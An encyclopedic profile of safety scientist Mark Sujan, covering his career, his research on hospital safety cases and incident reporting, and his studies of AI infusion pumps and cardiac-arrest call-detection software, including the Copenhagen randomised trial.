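# Mark Sujan: career and work in human factors, patient safety and AI assurance

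## Education, posts and professional roles

Mark Sujan is a chartered ergonomist who works in the United Kingdom on patient safety and the safety of systems that use artificial intelligence (AI). He is Professor of Safety Science at the University of York, where he belongs to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA), which researches the safety of AI and autonomous systems. He also teaches part-time at the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient-safety problems in England.

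Sujan studies what happens once an organisation puts an AI model to work among busy people, whereas much research on AI safety looks at how developers train a model and how it behaves in tests. He argued in the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Spotlight profile* (2024), an interview that announced his York post, that safety problems in healthcare typically arise when AI enters a clinical system and people start using it. If he is right, good data and sound machine-learning practice cannot show whether a doctor will notice a wrong output during a shift.

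His discipline is human factors, also called ergonomics. Ergonomists study how people interact with tools, tasks, colleagues and organisations, and design those interactions to improve both performance and well-being. Sujan and Pickup (2026), in *Human Factors and Ergonomics*, trace the discipline to the Second World War, when specialists from several fields worked together on practical problems in military operations. Sujan objects when people blame an accident on "the human factor", because ergonomists work on the design of systems and do not treat the person's mistake as the explanation.

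A sociotechnical system consists of people, technology, tasks and organisation, considered as a whole. Sujan used breast screening as an example in the York interview. Two people now read each mammogram, but a hospital with a backlog might keep one reader and give that person an AI tool. Besides reducing the number of readers, this may change how the work flows and how colleagues relate to each other. It also makes the remaining reader depend on an interface that may or may not make the tool's errors easy to see.

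Safety assurance is the work of developing and checking reasons to be confident that a system is acceptably safe. One product is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use and setting.

### From railways to a medical school

Antonio Rizzo, a cognitive scientist at the University of Siena, supervised Sujan's doctorate. He introduced Sujan to the work of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky and to the socio-cultural tradition, the view that people think through tools, language and interaction with others. Sujan told the Centre for Assuring Autonomy that their conversations changed how he looked at work and its safety, and that there was "no going back". This influence fits his later complaint that people ask whether hospital AI can do what a clinician does now and forget that a new tool changes the work around it.

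York, HSSIB and Sujan's other employers and partners publish profiles of him that omit the university, subject and year of his doctorate and list no earlier degree. Rizzo's post at Siena is not evidence that Siena awarded the doctorate.

Sujan began in railway safety and then worked in aviation and the petrochemical industry, though the dates and employers are again unpublished. These industries already recognised human factors as a discipline. In a Patient Safety Spotlight interview before his York appointment, Sujan recalled that aviation had dedicated laboratories and specialist staff, and that pilots' and air traffic controllers' contracts allowed them time to talk to him. He also found the work abstract and rather distant from anyone it might help.

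Sujan said he came to healthcare by "pure coincidence". The National Patient Safety Agency, then new (he dates its founding to 2002), asked him to do a project on patient identification, which means making sure that a treatment or test result goes to the right person. Few people in patient safety had a human factors background at the time, and more offers followed.

Sujan joined Warwick Medical School as a lecturer in patient safety. The university wanted an outsider with human factors expertise rather than a clinician with an interest in safety. He stayed for about 15 years. The exact years do not appear in his public profiles, but he says he started after the patient-identification project. There he developed a master's module, "A systems approach to patient safety", which he describes as only the second of its kind in the UK.

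Some colleagues at the school thought his work was not science, and he has called the experience "a bit of a culture shock". This is only his account, and he does not put all the blame on the doctors. The rigour of medical research impressed him, and he says he now often asks safety scientists in other industries whether they have solid evidence for their claims. He and several co-authors asked a similar question about safety cases in a review of how different industries use them.

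His methods also changed in hospitals. Emergency department staff don't have an hour to spare for a researcher, so an observer has to understand quickly what is happening. He concluded that tools from other industries have to be adapted for healthcare, and that whoever introduces them has to make a strong case for their benefit.

### Company and investigation teaching

Sujan founded Human Factors Everywhere and is its managing director, according to iheed's *Dr Mark Sujan*, a profile from a medical-education company. The firm contributes ergonomics to applied research projects and sells consultancy and training in several safety-critical industries. Q community's *Mark Sujan*, a member page at a British network for healthcare improvement, lists it as a limited company. Neither page gives a founding date. He kept the company after he took the York chair, and Class Professional's *Mark Sujan*,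 a publisher's author page, lists both roles.

At the time of the Spotlight interview, the company was his main occupation. He also held a visiting post at the University of Oxford and an honorary associate professorship at Warwick, and worked part-time for the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), HSSIB's predecessor. There he taught investigation science, the methods for finding out how an incident happened, to the branch's investigators and to National Health Service (NHS) staff.

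Sujan continued to teach at the new body, HSSIB. Its staff profile *Mark Sujan*, last updated on 1 December 2025, lists him as Senior Investigation Science Educator. He helps deliver one course on overseeing the response to patient-safety incidents and another on thematic analysis, a way of finding recurring patterns in material such as interviews and incident reports. He also represents HSSIB in discussions with other organisations about AI and digital health.

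Sujan regards this kind of training as useful but insufficient. In the Spotlight interview he said that the NHS employed five human factors specialists, while aviation and nuclear power had whole departments of them. He thinks courses for enthusiastic clinicians make hospitals more receptive, but that hospitals also need specialists on staff for others to consult. He has an interest in the matter because his company sells ergonomics expertise, but anyone who thinks short courses are enough still has to answer his comparison with aviation and nuclear power.

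### Two relations with York

Sujan was an outside partner of the University of York before he worked for it. Its Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP), which ran from 2018 to 2024 with support from the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, funded research projects with outside partners. Sujan led one of these projects, on AI in patient care, while at Human Factors Everywhere. The programme also collaborated with his professional institute on a white paper about human factors in healthcare AI.

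On 27 September 2024, York announced that Sujan was joining as Chair in Safety Science. By then the AAIP had become the CfAA. "Chair" is the British term for a professorship, so this is the same post as the "Professor of Safety Science" in other profiles. He works there on human-centred AI, which he defines as a systems-based approach to designing and assuring AI technologies. He kept his HSSIB job because it let him keep working in both academia and practice.

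In the interview that accompanied the announcement, he separated the problems of AI already in use, or close to it, from those of systems further off. He worried most in the near term about organisational readiness, because many organisations were keen to adopt AI but did not know what policies they needed to assure it once it was running. He also thought regulators and standards bodies were issuing documents so fast that they confused the people who had to follow them.

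Sujan identified societal and existential risks from future AI and doubted that traditional risk assessment could handle them. Such assessment usually starts from a description of the system and its surroundings, which nobody can yet provide for these technologies. He proposed seeking assurance that institutions can respond as circumstances change, and giving lay people a say in what counts as a risk. He offered this as a research direction and had no finished method.

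### The professional institute

The Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF) is the UK professional body for the discipline. According to the annual reports in the Open Charities file *Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors*, it had 2,175 members at the end of 2024, 573 of them chartered, as Sujan is. Members elect the trustees, who are unpaid.

Sujan joined the council of trustees in April 2020, and the reports for 2021 and 2022 also list him. The Charity Commission's register entry, *Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors*, gives his appointment date as 15 April 2024. This must be a second appointment, and the published lists don't show whether he served continuously. The Open Charities list of trustees still names him and includes people who joined on 13 April 2026, so he was in office at least until then.

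He is also a fellow of the institute. An older biography from the same medical-education company, iheed's *Mark Sujan*, also lists him as a fellow of the Higher Education Academy, which recognises university teaching, and of the Safety and Reliability Society.

Sujan chairs the CIEHF's special interest group on AI and digital health, and HSSIB still listed him in that role in December 2025. The institute listed the group as new in its report for 2020 but did not name a founder. He also sat on the institute's Covid-19 response team that year, which produced guidance within weeks, sometimes days, with help from more than 100 volunteer authors and advisers. The CIEHF said in the report that the team's work on ventilators "appeared to influence government policy" on their manufacture, but gave no further evidence.

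### Collaborators

Ibrahim Habli, research director of the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA), is the colleague who most directly links Sujan's hospital research and AI work. Habli, a computer scientist, completed his doctorate at York in 2009. The CfAA's *Our team* records that he won an industrial fellowship in 2015 and used it to work with the NHS on evidence for the safety of digital health systems.

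Four others at York co-wrote the BIG Argument, a framework for AI safety cases, with Habli and Sujan. John McDermid directs the centre and has worked on the safety of computer-controlled systems for almost forty years. Richard Hawkins, a former software safety engineer at BAE Systems, specialises in safety cases for autonomous systems that use AI. Yan Jia studies AI that advises clinicians, for instance on sepsis or weaning patients from a ventilator, and how such systems should explain their advice. Colin Paterson works on autonomous systems that must operate under uncertainty.

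Sujan's co-authors on patient safety come mostly from medicine and ergonomics. Rankless' *Mark Sujan*, an automated citation index, lists 67 papers under his name and includes Habli, emergency physician Matthew Cooke and Warwick colleague Peter Spurgeon among his co-authors. Laura Pickup trained as a physiotherapist and worked in the NHS before taking a doctorate in human factors. Helen Vosper leads on patient safety at the University of Aberdeen's medical school and holds the same part-time teaching title at HSSIB as Sujan.

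In *The contribution of human factors and ergonomics to the design and delivery*, Sujan, Pickup and colleagues (2021) judged that the professionalisation of human factors in healthcare was "still in its infancy" and drew on the CIEHF's work for a plan to advance it. The co-authors included Vosper; Paul Bowie and Sue Hignett, who had served with Sujan on the Covid-19 team; and Noorzaman Rashid, then the institute's chief executive. The plan is therefore largely the profession's own account of what healthcare needs from it.

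### Three teaching books

*Building Safer Healthcare Systems* (2019), which Sujan wrote with Spurgeon and others, has had the most official use. HSSIB's profile describes it as the basis for the national patient safety syllabus that NHS England adopted. The York and iheed profiles use almost the same sentence, so all three probably draw on a single biography and do not confirm one another. None of them identifies which parts of the book went into the syllabus.

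York lists teaching the syllabus among his activities. Loughborough University's *Meet the team* includes him in the teaching faculty of its human factors hub, whose staff have led a project to deliver the syllabus since 2022. The CIEHF contributed to the consultation on the syllabus in 2020, the year he joined its council.

The second book, *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Health and Social Care: An Applied Approach* (2025), is a textbook for people with no background in the subject. Sujan is its lead author. It should help health and social care staff start using the discipline's principles in their everyday work.

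Cambridge University Press published the short volume by Sujan and Pickup in June 2026, in its Elements series on improving quality and safety in healthcare. It is free to download. The volume covers the discipline's principles, then their application to the design of buildings and medical devices, learning from patient-safety incidents, and safety investigations.

It then gives about six pages to a critical reflection, in which Sujan and Pickup accept some of the Warwick sceptics' criticisms of the field. They find that the field's concepts remain ambiguous, that it needs a stronger evidence base, and that nobody has yet made a compelling business case for it. They call for career pathways for specialists, a place for human factors in regulation, and evaluation methods suited to complex systems.

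## Patient-safety research and safety cases for hospitals

The NHS introduced incident reporting around 2003, modelled on commercial aviation. A nurse or doctor who sees something go wrong files a report, and the hospital looks for causes it can remove. In *Safety Management in High-Risk Industries*, Sujan (2018) called the yearly number of reports "staggering" but questioned how much reporting had helped patients. Sujan and his co-authors pointed out elsewhere that incidents in healthcare are more frequent and usually less severe than in other industries. Hospitals therefore cannot analyse every report in depth. Many managers also treat the number of reports as a measure of how often things go wrong, although research has found it a poor one.

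### Learning from harm and from ordinary work

For *An organisation without a memory*, Sujan (2015) interviewed 35 healthcare professionals in two NHS organisations and looked for recurring themes in their answers. The title reverses that of *An organisation with a memory*, the 2000 government report that recommended the reporting system. A 2015 summary on PSNet, an American patient-safety site, lists the barriers he found: frontline staff were unfamiliar with the system, received poor feedback and feared repercussions. Staff also described learning by talking problems over informally with a line manager, a peer or someone in another department. The study identified barriers but was too small to measure how common they are across the NHS.

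In 2008 the Health Foundation, a UK charity, commissioned the Safer Clinical Systems programme in four NHS organisations. One was Hereford Hospital, where the project team had very few incident reports and could learn little from them about the conditions that produce errors. The University of Warwick's project page *Proactive Risk Monitoring in Healthcare* describes PRIMO, a tool that Sujan and his colleagues developed to work alongside incident reporting. They piloted it during 2009 in the hospital dispensary, where staff prepare medicines.

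Staff who use PRIMO describe "hassle", which Sujan defines loosely as anything that causes people problems in their daily work, such as a missing drip stand. They do not have to admit to a mistake, and their accounts usually include how they coped, for example by asking a colleague for help or deciding which task could wait.

Sujan and his co-authors described the process in a 2011 paper. In 2012 he published fuller results, including the effect on staff attitudes and behaviour. Attitudes improved in the one dispensary studied, but this does not show that fewer patients received the wrong medicine. A second phase, from 2011 to 2013, introduced the tool in two more NHS organisations. In his 2018 working paper, Sujan cited the 2012 study as evidence that local methods of this kind can engage staff in reporting and learning, but he cited other people's research for an effect on patient safety.

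Sujan was as interested in how staff coped with everyday hassles as in the hassles themselves. If staff keep patients safe by adjusting to problems all day, a hospital that studies only its failures misses much of what protects patients. In *The Role of Dynamic Trade-Offs in Creating Safety*, Sujan, Spurgeon and Cooke (2015) applied this idea to how emergency care staff hand patients over from one team or service to another. The same idea underlies Safety-II, an approach that studies how everyday work usually succeeds as well as how it fails. By 2017 Sujan was criticising incident reporting explicitly from a Safety-II perspective. He has also co-written research that uses the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which maps the functions in a piece of work and how variation in one affects the others.

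He has also written about the approach's difficulties. *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (2022), by Merel Verhagen, Marit De Vos, Sujan and a fourth author, appears in White Rose Research Online's list *Items where authors include "Sujan, Mark"*. Some difficulties are plain from his hospital work. Gathering accounts of everyday work takes staff time, which he had found scarce in emergency departments. When staff work around a fault, they can also hide it from the managers who could fix it. For example, a nurse who borrows a drip stand from the next ward solves the problem for one patient but leaves that ward short.

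### How a hospital safety case works

Sujan turned to the safety case as a way for hospitals to decide which known risks to reduce and which to accept, and to explain why. Patient Safety Learning's *The development of safety cases for healthcare services* (2015) summarises a paper in which he and his colleagues presented two examples covering whole services, at a time when most earlier interest had been in devices and software. In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) recalled that this research had dealt with processes such as the handover from a hospital's day team to its night team. The researchers aimed to help staff think ahead about risks and choose improvements, and did not set an acceptable level of risk.

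In *Safety cases for digital health innovations*, Sujan and Habli (2021) worked through the steps for a smart infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein and checks the dose against a digital drug library. They used a national investigation that HSIB had published in December 2020.

In the version that Habli, White and colleagues drew from NHS standards in *What is the Safety Case for Health IT?* (2018), the argument starts from the claim that a system is safe to use in a defined care setting. The hospital therefore has to define both the system and the setting. The system here includes more than the pump, because hospital staff write the drug library and the pump exchanges data with other computers. Its users include doctors as well as nurses.

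The team then lists the hazards. The NHS standards define a hazard as a potential source of harm to a patient, and a risk as the severity of that harm combined with its likelihood. Technical failure of the pump is an obvious hazard. A team that looks only at the device may overlook the hazard that doctors may confuse drug concentrations because the hospital's drug libraries are not standardised.

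The team records a control for each hazard, or its reasons for not having one. A hospital may keep non-standard libraries, but it then has to record its reasons and explain how it will prevent the confusion. Evidence that the controls work can come from design documents, tests and observation of the pump in use. For instance, staff can audit the pump's event log to see whether users override the pump more often than the hospital assumed.

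Some risk always remains. Under the NHS standards, the team may accept it if it falls within a limit set in advance, or if further control is impracticable and the clinical benefits outweigh the risk. Habli and his co-authors gave the example of switching from one computer system to another, which may endanger many patients during the changeover but be worthwhile because of what the new system can do. The team has to revisit the argument whenever something changes, including when it updates the drug library or fails to update it.

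Sujan and Habli compared a safety case to the discussion section of a research paper, where researchers explain what their evidence supports and where it is weak. In his 2018 working paper, Sujan imagined engineers estimating how often a radically new train-braking system will fail from only a few laboratory tests. The number alone would not show that it rests on weaker evidence than an estimate based on years of service. Good practice is therefore to add a "confidence argument", which explains how far a reader can trust the evidence.

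### What six industries do, and why healthcare differs

The 2016 paper drew on a review of safety cases in six UK industries. Experts on each industry carried out rapid literature reviews between January and March 2011, two other experts checked each review, and people from industry and healthcare discussed the results at a workshop. Safety cases came into use in the nuclear, petrochemical and railway industries after disasters.

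| Industry | What led to safety cases | A problem the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Windscale fire, 1957 | The regulator had seen common failings in every quality it asks for |
| Petrochemicals | Seveso accident, 1976; Piper Alpha oil platform explosion, 1988 | Reports run to several hundred pages, and an outside consultant may write them |
| Railways | King's Cross fire, 1987; Clapham rail crash, 1988; privatisation | Too much else changed to isolate the effect |
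| Defence | Revised procurement standard, 1996 | Some became a "paper exercise" |
| Civil aviation | Regulatory approval of ground-based services | Regulators may lack staff who can review technical arguments |
| Cars | More complex electronics; an international standard | Bulky documents concentrate on process |

Regulators in these industries mostly set goals and leave each operator to show how it meets them. Detailed rules work well for familiar technology but go out of date quickly when the technology changes. The usual goal is to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means an operator must keep reducing a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This principle goes back to a 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board employee. Applying it can be controversial. British Rail calculated that automatic train protection across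 the network would cost far more than it was worth, and the decision not to install it was heavily criticised.

The reviewers found no empirical evidence that regulation with safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries had adopted them because stating safety reasoning explicitly seems plainly better than leaving it unstated. Aircraft certification does not require safety cases, yet accidents are extremely rare. An official evaluation of the British rules on major chemical hazards found no direct evidence that they had reduced the risk of accidents. However, a study of oil and gas in Australia and New Zealand reported that the sector still accepted safety cases as the most effective approach, although this does not show that they reduced accidents. The reviewers looked only at fields where safety cases already played an important part, so they could not compare those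 fields with others that did not rely on them.

Healthcare lacks much of what makes safety cases workable elsewhere. Around 20 bodies regulate health and social care in England and follow different principles. Several rely on inspections and data about past harm. In 2016 only one UK health authority required safety cases, and only for software. Hospitals also had no shared idea of acceptable risk, so each improvement team decided which risks to tackle and how far to reduce them.

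Sujan and colleagues concluded that asking hospitals to prove themselves acceptably safe might be "an uphill struggle" and perhaps not even sensible in the short term. They recommended a more modest use of safety cases, in which a hospital describes its current risks and discusses them with its regulators. Regulators would have to assure hospitals that they would not suffer for being candid. Sujan and colleagues also called on regulators to harmonise their approaches, national health systems to define acceptable risk, and researchers to develop training and find out whether safety cases work.

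### What hospital teams managed

A later phase of Safer Clinical Systems tested the method on clinical pathways, the sequences of care that patients pass through. A team at Warwick developed the programme, and Liberati, Martin and colleagues evaluated it independently of that team in *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (2023). The Health Foundation funded the programme, the evaluation and Sujan's 2016 paper. Nine NHS hospital sites took part between 2011 and 2016, with projects on topics including prescribing errors, sepsis and handover. Liberati and colleagues drew on 143 interviews with programme leaders, clinical teams and senior managers, and analysed 13 safety cases. One more team was due to write a safety case but could not finish the programme.

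The teams were good at finding hazards. The 11 documents that included a hazard count listed between 5 and 99 hazards, with a median of 22. People who had worked in a hospital for years learned new things about their colleagues' work. They fixed some problems themselves, usually where communication was poor or nobody was clearly responsible for a task.

The teams had much more trouble with the rest of the argument. Some could not decide where a pathway began and ended, since each one involved dozens of devices, computer systems and meetings. Writing was slow, and clinicians had little experience of building a case from claims and evidence. No team could make an unambiguous, strongly argued claim of safety, and none explicitly discussed whether it had reduced risk as low as reasonably practicable. Some listed what they had done instead of showing how safe the pathway had become. Statistical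 checks did not support some of the improvements the teams claimed.

Ward teams also could not fix many of the worst hazards. They could not hire more staff or make two hospitals' computer systems work together, and often the hospital board could not either. Some senior leaders wondered what a safety case added to the risk register they already kept. Others worried that one well-documented danger would draw money away from places where patients were already coming to harm. One leader compared the usual practice to councils waiting for a death before paying for a road crossing.

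These results fit the 2016 recommendation rather well. The clinicians could describe their risks but could not demonstrate safety, which trained safety engineers do in other industries. Liberati and colleagues concluded that hospitals would need dedicated specialists and could not simply ask more of clinical staff. Sujan also argues that hospitals need human factors specialists, but unlike him, these researchers do not sell ergonomics services.

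### Safety cases for health software

Software is the only area where the NHS has routinely asked for safety cases. Researchers reviewed 850 software-related events reported in England between 2005 and 2011, judged 68 per cent hazardous and linked 3 per cent to patient harm, including three deaths. Two NHS standards, one for manufacturers and one for the organisations that use their products, require a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. An experienced clinician, the clinical safety officer, leads the work.

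Habli, Sujan and three co-authors studied how people apply these standards. In February and March 2016 NHS Digital, the body then responsible for health service data and IT, ran three one-day workshops for 34 clinicians, engineers and safety assessors. Five of its safety experts then reviewed the reports for 20 systems, including electronic prescribing, health records and bed management. NHS Digital chose the participants and the reports, and two of the study's authors worked there. The participants also had expertise in the subject, so practice elsewhere may well have been weaker.

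The researchers found that the process was systematic and clinicians were strongly involved, but the content was often thin. Most reports lacked a detailed description of the system and its clinical setting. Care varies so much from place to place that, as one participant put it, "if you ask 24 clinicians about e-prescribing you'll get 24 different answers". Some hospitals used the manufacturer's hazard log without adapting it to their own wards. Teams had little data, so they estimated likelihood by judgement, which they seldom explained. The most common controls were training and reliance on clinicians' expertise, although participants generally considered training a weak control.

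Hospitals also often did the analysis too late to have much influence on how they introduced the software, and participants complained that nobody funded the work. They wanted the NHS to publish anonymised hazard logs so that each hospital would not have to start from scratch. Habli and colleagues considered the lack of good public examples a major gap.

Five years after the workshops, Sujan and Habli examined HSIB's suggestion that hospitals use safety cases for smart pumps. They answered their subtitle's question, "Can they work?", with a qualified yes. They thought safety cases could help a hospital understand what it was changing when it bought new technology, which the hospitals in the HSIB investigation had not understood well. Sujan and Habli recommended that hospitals use safety cases first as a tool for improvement, not as a legal requirement.

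An Australian report had identified five criteria for a successful safety case regime, including a competent, independent regulator and workforce involvement. Sujan and Habli judged that most health systems did not meet them. Even in England, the authorities enforced the software standards only for systems that connected directly to the national infrastructure.

They also explained why decades of use had produced so little evidence on whether safety cases work. The disasters that safety cases are meant to prevent are too rare for useful statistics, and users often fail to specify what benefit they expect or how it should come about. Healthcare may be a better place to test safety cases, they suggested, because patients are harmed often enough for researchers to measure a change.

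### The paperwork objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a critique of safety cases in 2011. Sujan and colleagues cited it in 2016 on the lack of evidence that safety cases work, and for the point that some American defence systems do not use them. They also cited her warning that understaffed regulators find it hard to build up the expertise to judge safety cases, because each one has its own arguments and evidence.

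A related worry is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for what supports a belief and overlook what contradicts it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), by Sujan's York colleague Richard Hawkins, links it to the pressure to "show the system is safe". A team that writes its safety case afterwards, to meet a documentation requirement, is especially prone to this bias, and the safety case is likely to be "shelf-ware" that has no influence on the system.

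The standard example of a flawed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found serious weaknesses in how the organisations responsible had written and assessed the safety case, as part of a wider "tick-box" approach to safety. Habli and colleagues found a similar, though far less dramatic, problem in NHS software. Organisations that did provide resources for safety analysis typically used them to confirm that a risk was acceptable rather than to assess whether it was.

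Sujan's reply is that these failures come from the purpose safety cases are used for, and that this purpose can change. In his 2018 paper he noted that Haddon-Cave still regarded safety cases as central to making an organisation's risks explicit, so that others could criticise them. Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, had argued that a safety case should primarily assure the company itself, with the regulator's requirements second. In November 2023, two months after Liberati's study appeared, Sujan and Habli defended the method again. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of their piece, *Changing the patient safety mindset* (2023), they considered the method a valuable addition to patient-safety practice but acknowledged that its use for NHS software had a narrow technical focus and limited organisational support.

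The hospital trial gives this reply some support. A team that only wanted to confirm its pathway was safe would hardly have reported 99 ways it could fail, or called for radical redesign, as one did. Another team told its board that its processes were unsafe. People in these hospitals found real dangers but lacked the power or money to remove them, which was a bigger problem than confirmation bias.

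But no regulator required these safety cases. Boards are legally obliged to act on safety risks they learn of, yet Liberati and colleagues thought senior leaders may not have felt compelled to reduce the risks as far as practicable without such a requirement. A regulatory requirement could make leaders do more, but it could also bring back the pressure to write something reassuring. The researchers could not test which effect would be stronger, and poor data limited what they could learn about whether the safety cases had made patients safer.

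## Studies and guidance on AI in patient care

An intensive care unit in the English Midlands wanted to know how automation could help its staff give intravenous drugs. Sujan and a team of safety specialists met clinicians from the unit about once a month from September 2018 to May 2019, with funding from the AAIP. The unit already had smart pumps, which run at the rate a nurse sets. The team was interested in an AI pump that would monitor the patient's response and change or stop the infusion by itself.

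In the CIEHF's 2021 white paper *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, Sujan and his co-authors cited an estimate of up to 237 million medication errors a year in England, causing more than 700 deaths. They considered intravenous drugs particularly prone to error.

### What the nurse does at the pump

In the University of York's *Optimising the machine and the human* (2020), Sujan explained that a nurse who comes to adjust an insulin infusion may notice that the patient looks paler than usual and needs a different dose from the one an algorithm would predict. The nurse also talks to the patient and offers some comfort. When a second nurse checks the dose, the two can discuss the case, and a new colleague can learn from it.

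An autonomous pump could take over the calculation, the adjustment and the second check. The hospital would then have to find another time for the conversation and the teaching. Sujan doubted that a hospital short of money would let nurses keep the extra time with patients that developers often promise AI will provide. He feared that nurses would become "carers for AI rather than carers for people", supervising machines away from the bedside.

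The project's first paper on these problems was *Human factors challenges for the safe use of artificial intelligence* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2019). Two of its nine authors were patients, and they wrote the first draft. One problem it discusses is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system without checking it. In a study of doctors who were not heart specialists, incorrect computer advice lowered their accuracy in reading heart traces from 56 to 48 per cent. In another study, electronic prescribing software reduced errors when it worked but raised them by about a third when it missed a problem or gave wrong advice.

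A related worry is that people lose skills they rarely use. A nurse who rarely calculates a dose may do it badly when the pump fails. The white paper traces this concern to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including emergencies. People then have to take over under time pressure, using skills they have stopped practising.

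The handover from the pump to a nurse is hard to design. Suppose the pump is failing to control a patient's blood sugar. An early alarm may be false, but waiting longer leaves the nurse little time to act. The nurse also needs to know what the pump has already done. The pump, in turn, depends on information from staff. If a doctor gives another drug and nobody records it where the pump can read it, the pump will calculate the next dose as if the patient had not received that drug.

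Sujan and colleagues drew this evidence from older clinical software, aircraft and cars, not from autonomous infusion pumps, and they acknowledged that hospitals are not necessarily comparable to aviation or driving. The evidence gives developers good reason to test for these problems, but it does not show how often they would occur.

### Mapping infusion work with FRAM

The team used FRAM to study the work that a new pump would have to fit into. The method breaks work down into functions, which are things people or machines do, such as prescribing a drug or starting a pump. Each function has six aspects: input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. The analyst draws a line between two functions when the output of one affects an aspect of the other.

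The analyst then asks how each function varies on an ordinary day and follows the lines to see what else that variation affects. Several small variations can combine into a large effect, which is the "functional resonance" in the name. Like Safety-II, FRAM is based on the idea that success and failure both come from the adjustments people make when time and information are limited.

*Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) mapped 38 functions on a 20-bed unit, across seven areas of work from ordering a drug to monitoring the patient afterwards. Sujan and Dominic Furniss ran the analysis.

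Drug ordering illustrates the method. A nurse should have a written prescription before giving a drug, but in an emergency the doctor may order it aloud and write it down later. This gets the drug to the patient sooner, but it adds the task of making sure the written order follows. A pump that could not start without a prescription would delay urgent treatment, while one that accepted spoken orders would need a safe way to receive them.

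Nurses also have to decide which drugs to give first. A very sick patient may be on 10 to 20 infusions, with too few intravenous lines to run them all at once, and some drugs cannot share a line. If the patient's blood sugar suddenly rises, insulin becomes a higher priority. Sometimes a nurse runs a drug faster than normal to make room for the next, or uses an access point in poor condition because waiting would be worse.

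Double checks varied for a similar reason. A nurse was supposed to check a colleague's infusion but also to stay with her own patient. An experienced nurse giving a low-risk drug might therefore get only a quick confirmation, while a trainee giving a dangerous one would get a methodical check. Furniss and his co-authors deliberately did not label these variations good or bad, and they left out the usual lists of ways a task can fail. They thought someone looking for errors would condemn the quick check without considering what it made possible elsewhere on the ward.

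This helps designers see which adjustments a new pump must allow or replace. But the study covered a single unit, and the clinicians who described the work were also co-authors. Furniss and colleagues also did not measure how often a shortened check let an error through, which a hospital would want to know before deciding whether to automate the check.

Sujan, Habli and two others also interviewed 26 people about the safety of healthcare AI. Their paper appeared in *Safety Science* in November 2022, according to the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*. For the pump project as a whole, Sujan had wanted to hear from patients, nurses, doctors, developers and regulators. He wrote in the University of York's *A systems perspective of AI in healthcare* that both patients and staff thought personal contact during a pump check was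 very important.

Such a small number of interviews can show what worries people but not how common each worry is, so the findings are more persuasive alongside other studies. Huotari, Mikkonen and colleagues reviewed 26 qualitative studies in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026). They included this interview study, from which they used the views of four nurses and two pharmacists. Across the studies, health professionals expected AI to bring benefits but were concerned about its effects on their roles, on communication and on ethics.

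### Listening for cardiac arrest

The second case comes from ambulance control rooms. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) cites international evidence that call operators miss about 25 per cent of cardiac arrests that happen outside hospital. An operator who recognises the arrest can tell the caller how to start chest compressions. Each minute of delay before a defibrillator shock reduces the chance of survival by about 10 per cent.

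The Danish company Corti makes software that transcribes emergency calls and alerts the operator to signs of cardiac arrest, though the operator makes the final decision. Sujan and his co-authors wrote a protocol for studying this software at the Welsh Ambulance Service. They aimed to explore what ambulance staff and managers thought about its safety and to develop a clinical safety case for it.

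For the first aim, they planned 15 to 20 interviews. For the second, they would analyse the hazards, use the results to set requirements for the AI and its screen display, and test the system in a simulated control room without connecting it to live calls. Corti had trained the system on Danish, Swedish and two varieties of English, and was still testing British English. In Wales it would also have to understand Welsh, but few recordings of cardiac arrest calls in Welsh were available for training. The safety case would need evidence that the system could handle Welsh calls.

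Two of the six authors, Andreas Cleve and Lars Maaløe, disclosed in the paper that they worked for Corti. Their involvement gave the researchers access to design documents and to the people who had built the model, which outsiders rarely get. It also meant the study was not the kind of independent evaluation Sujan had called for in 2019, when he complained that developers did most of the testing themselves.

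#### The Copenhagen trial

Researchers had already tested such a system on live calls in Copenhagen. In the Patient Safety Spotlight interview, Sujan said that a prospective study in one call centre could not replicate the good results obtained from old recordings. The Welsh protocol identifies this study as the randomised trial by Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*.

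From September 2018 to December 2019, the software processed 169,049 emergency calls. When it detected a possible cardiac arrest, a computer randomly determined whether the dispatcher would see the alert. Blomberg and his co-authors excluded false alarms and several other kinds of call, such as those where somebody had already started resuscitation, which left 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Dispatcher saw the alert | Alert hidden |
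|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | about 1.7 minutes | about 1.7 minutes |
| Calls with resuscitation instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

The difference in recognition could be due to chance (P = 0.15). The software detected 85.0 per cent of the 1,110 relevant arrests among the processed calls, similar to its earlier 84.1 per cent on recordings, while the dispatchers detected 77.5 per cent. Sujan's summary is slightly misleading, because the model's accuracy carried over to live calls but the dispatchers did not improve significantly when they could see its alerts.

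False alarms may be part of the reason. Only 17.8 per cent of the software's alerts were correct, so a dispatcher who had seen several could reasonably doubt the next one. The dispatchers also could not find out what had prompted an alert. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* uses the tool as an example of AI that gives no explanation for its predictions. The trial did not test whether explanations or fewer false alarms would have changed what the dispatchers did.

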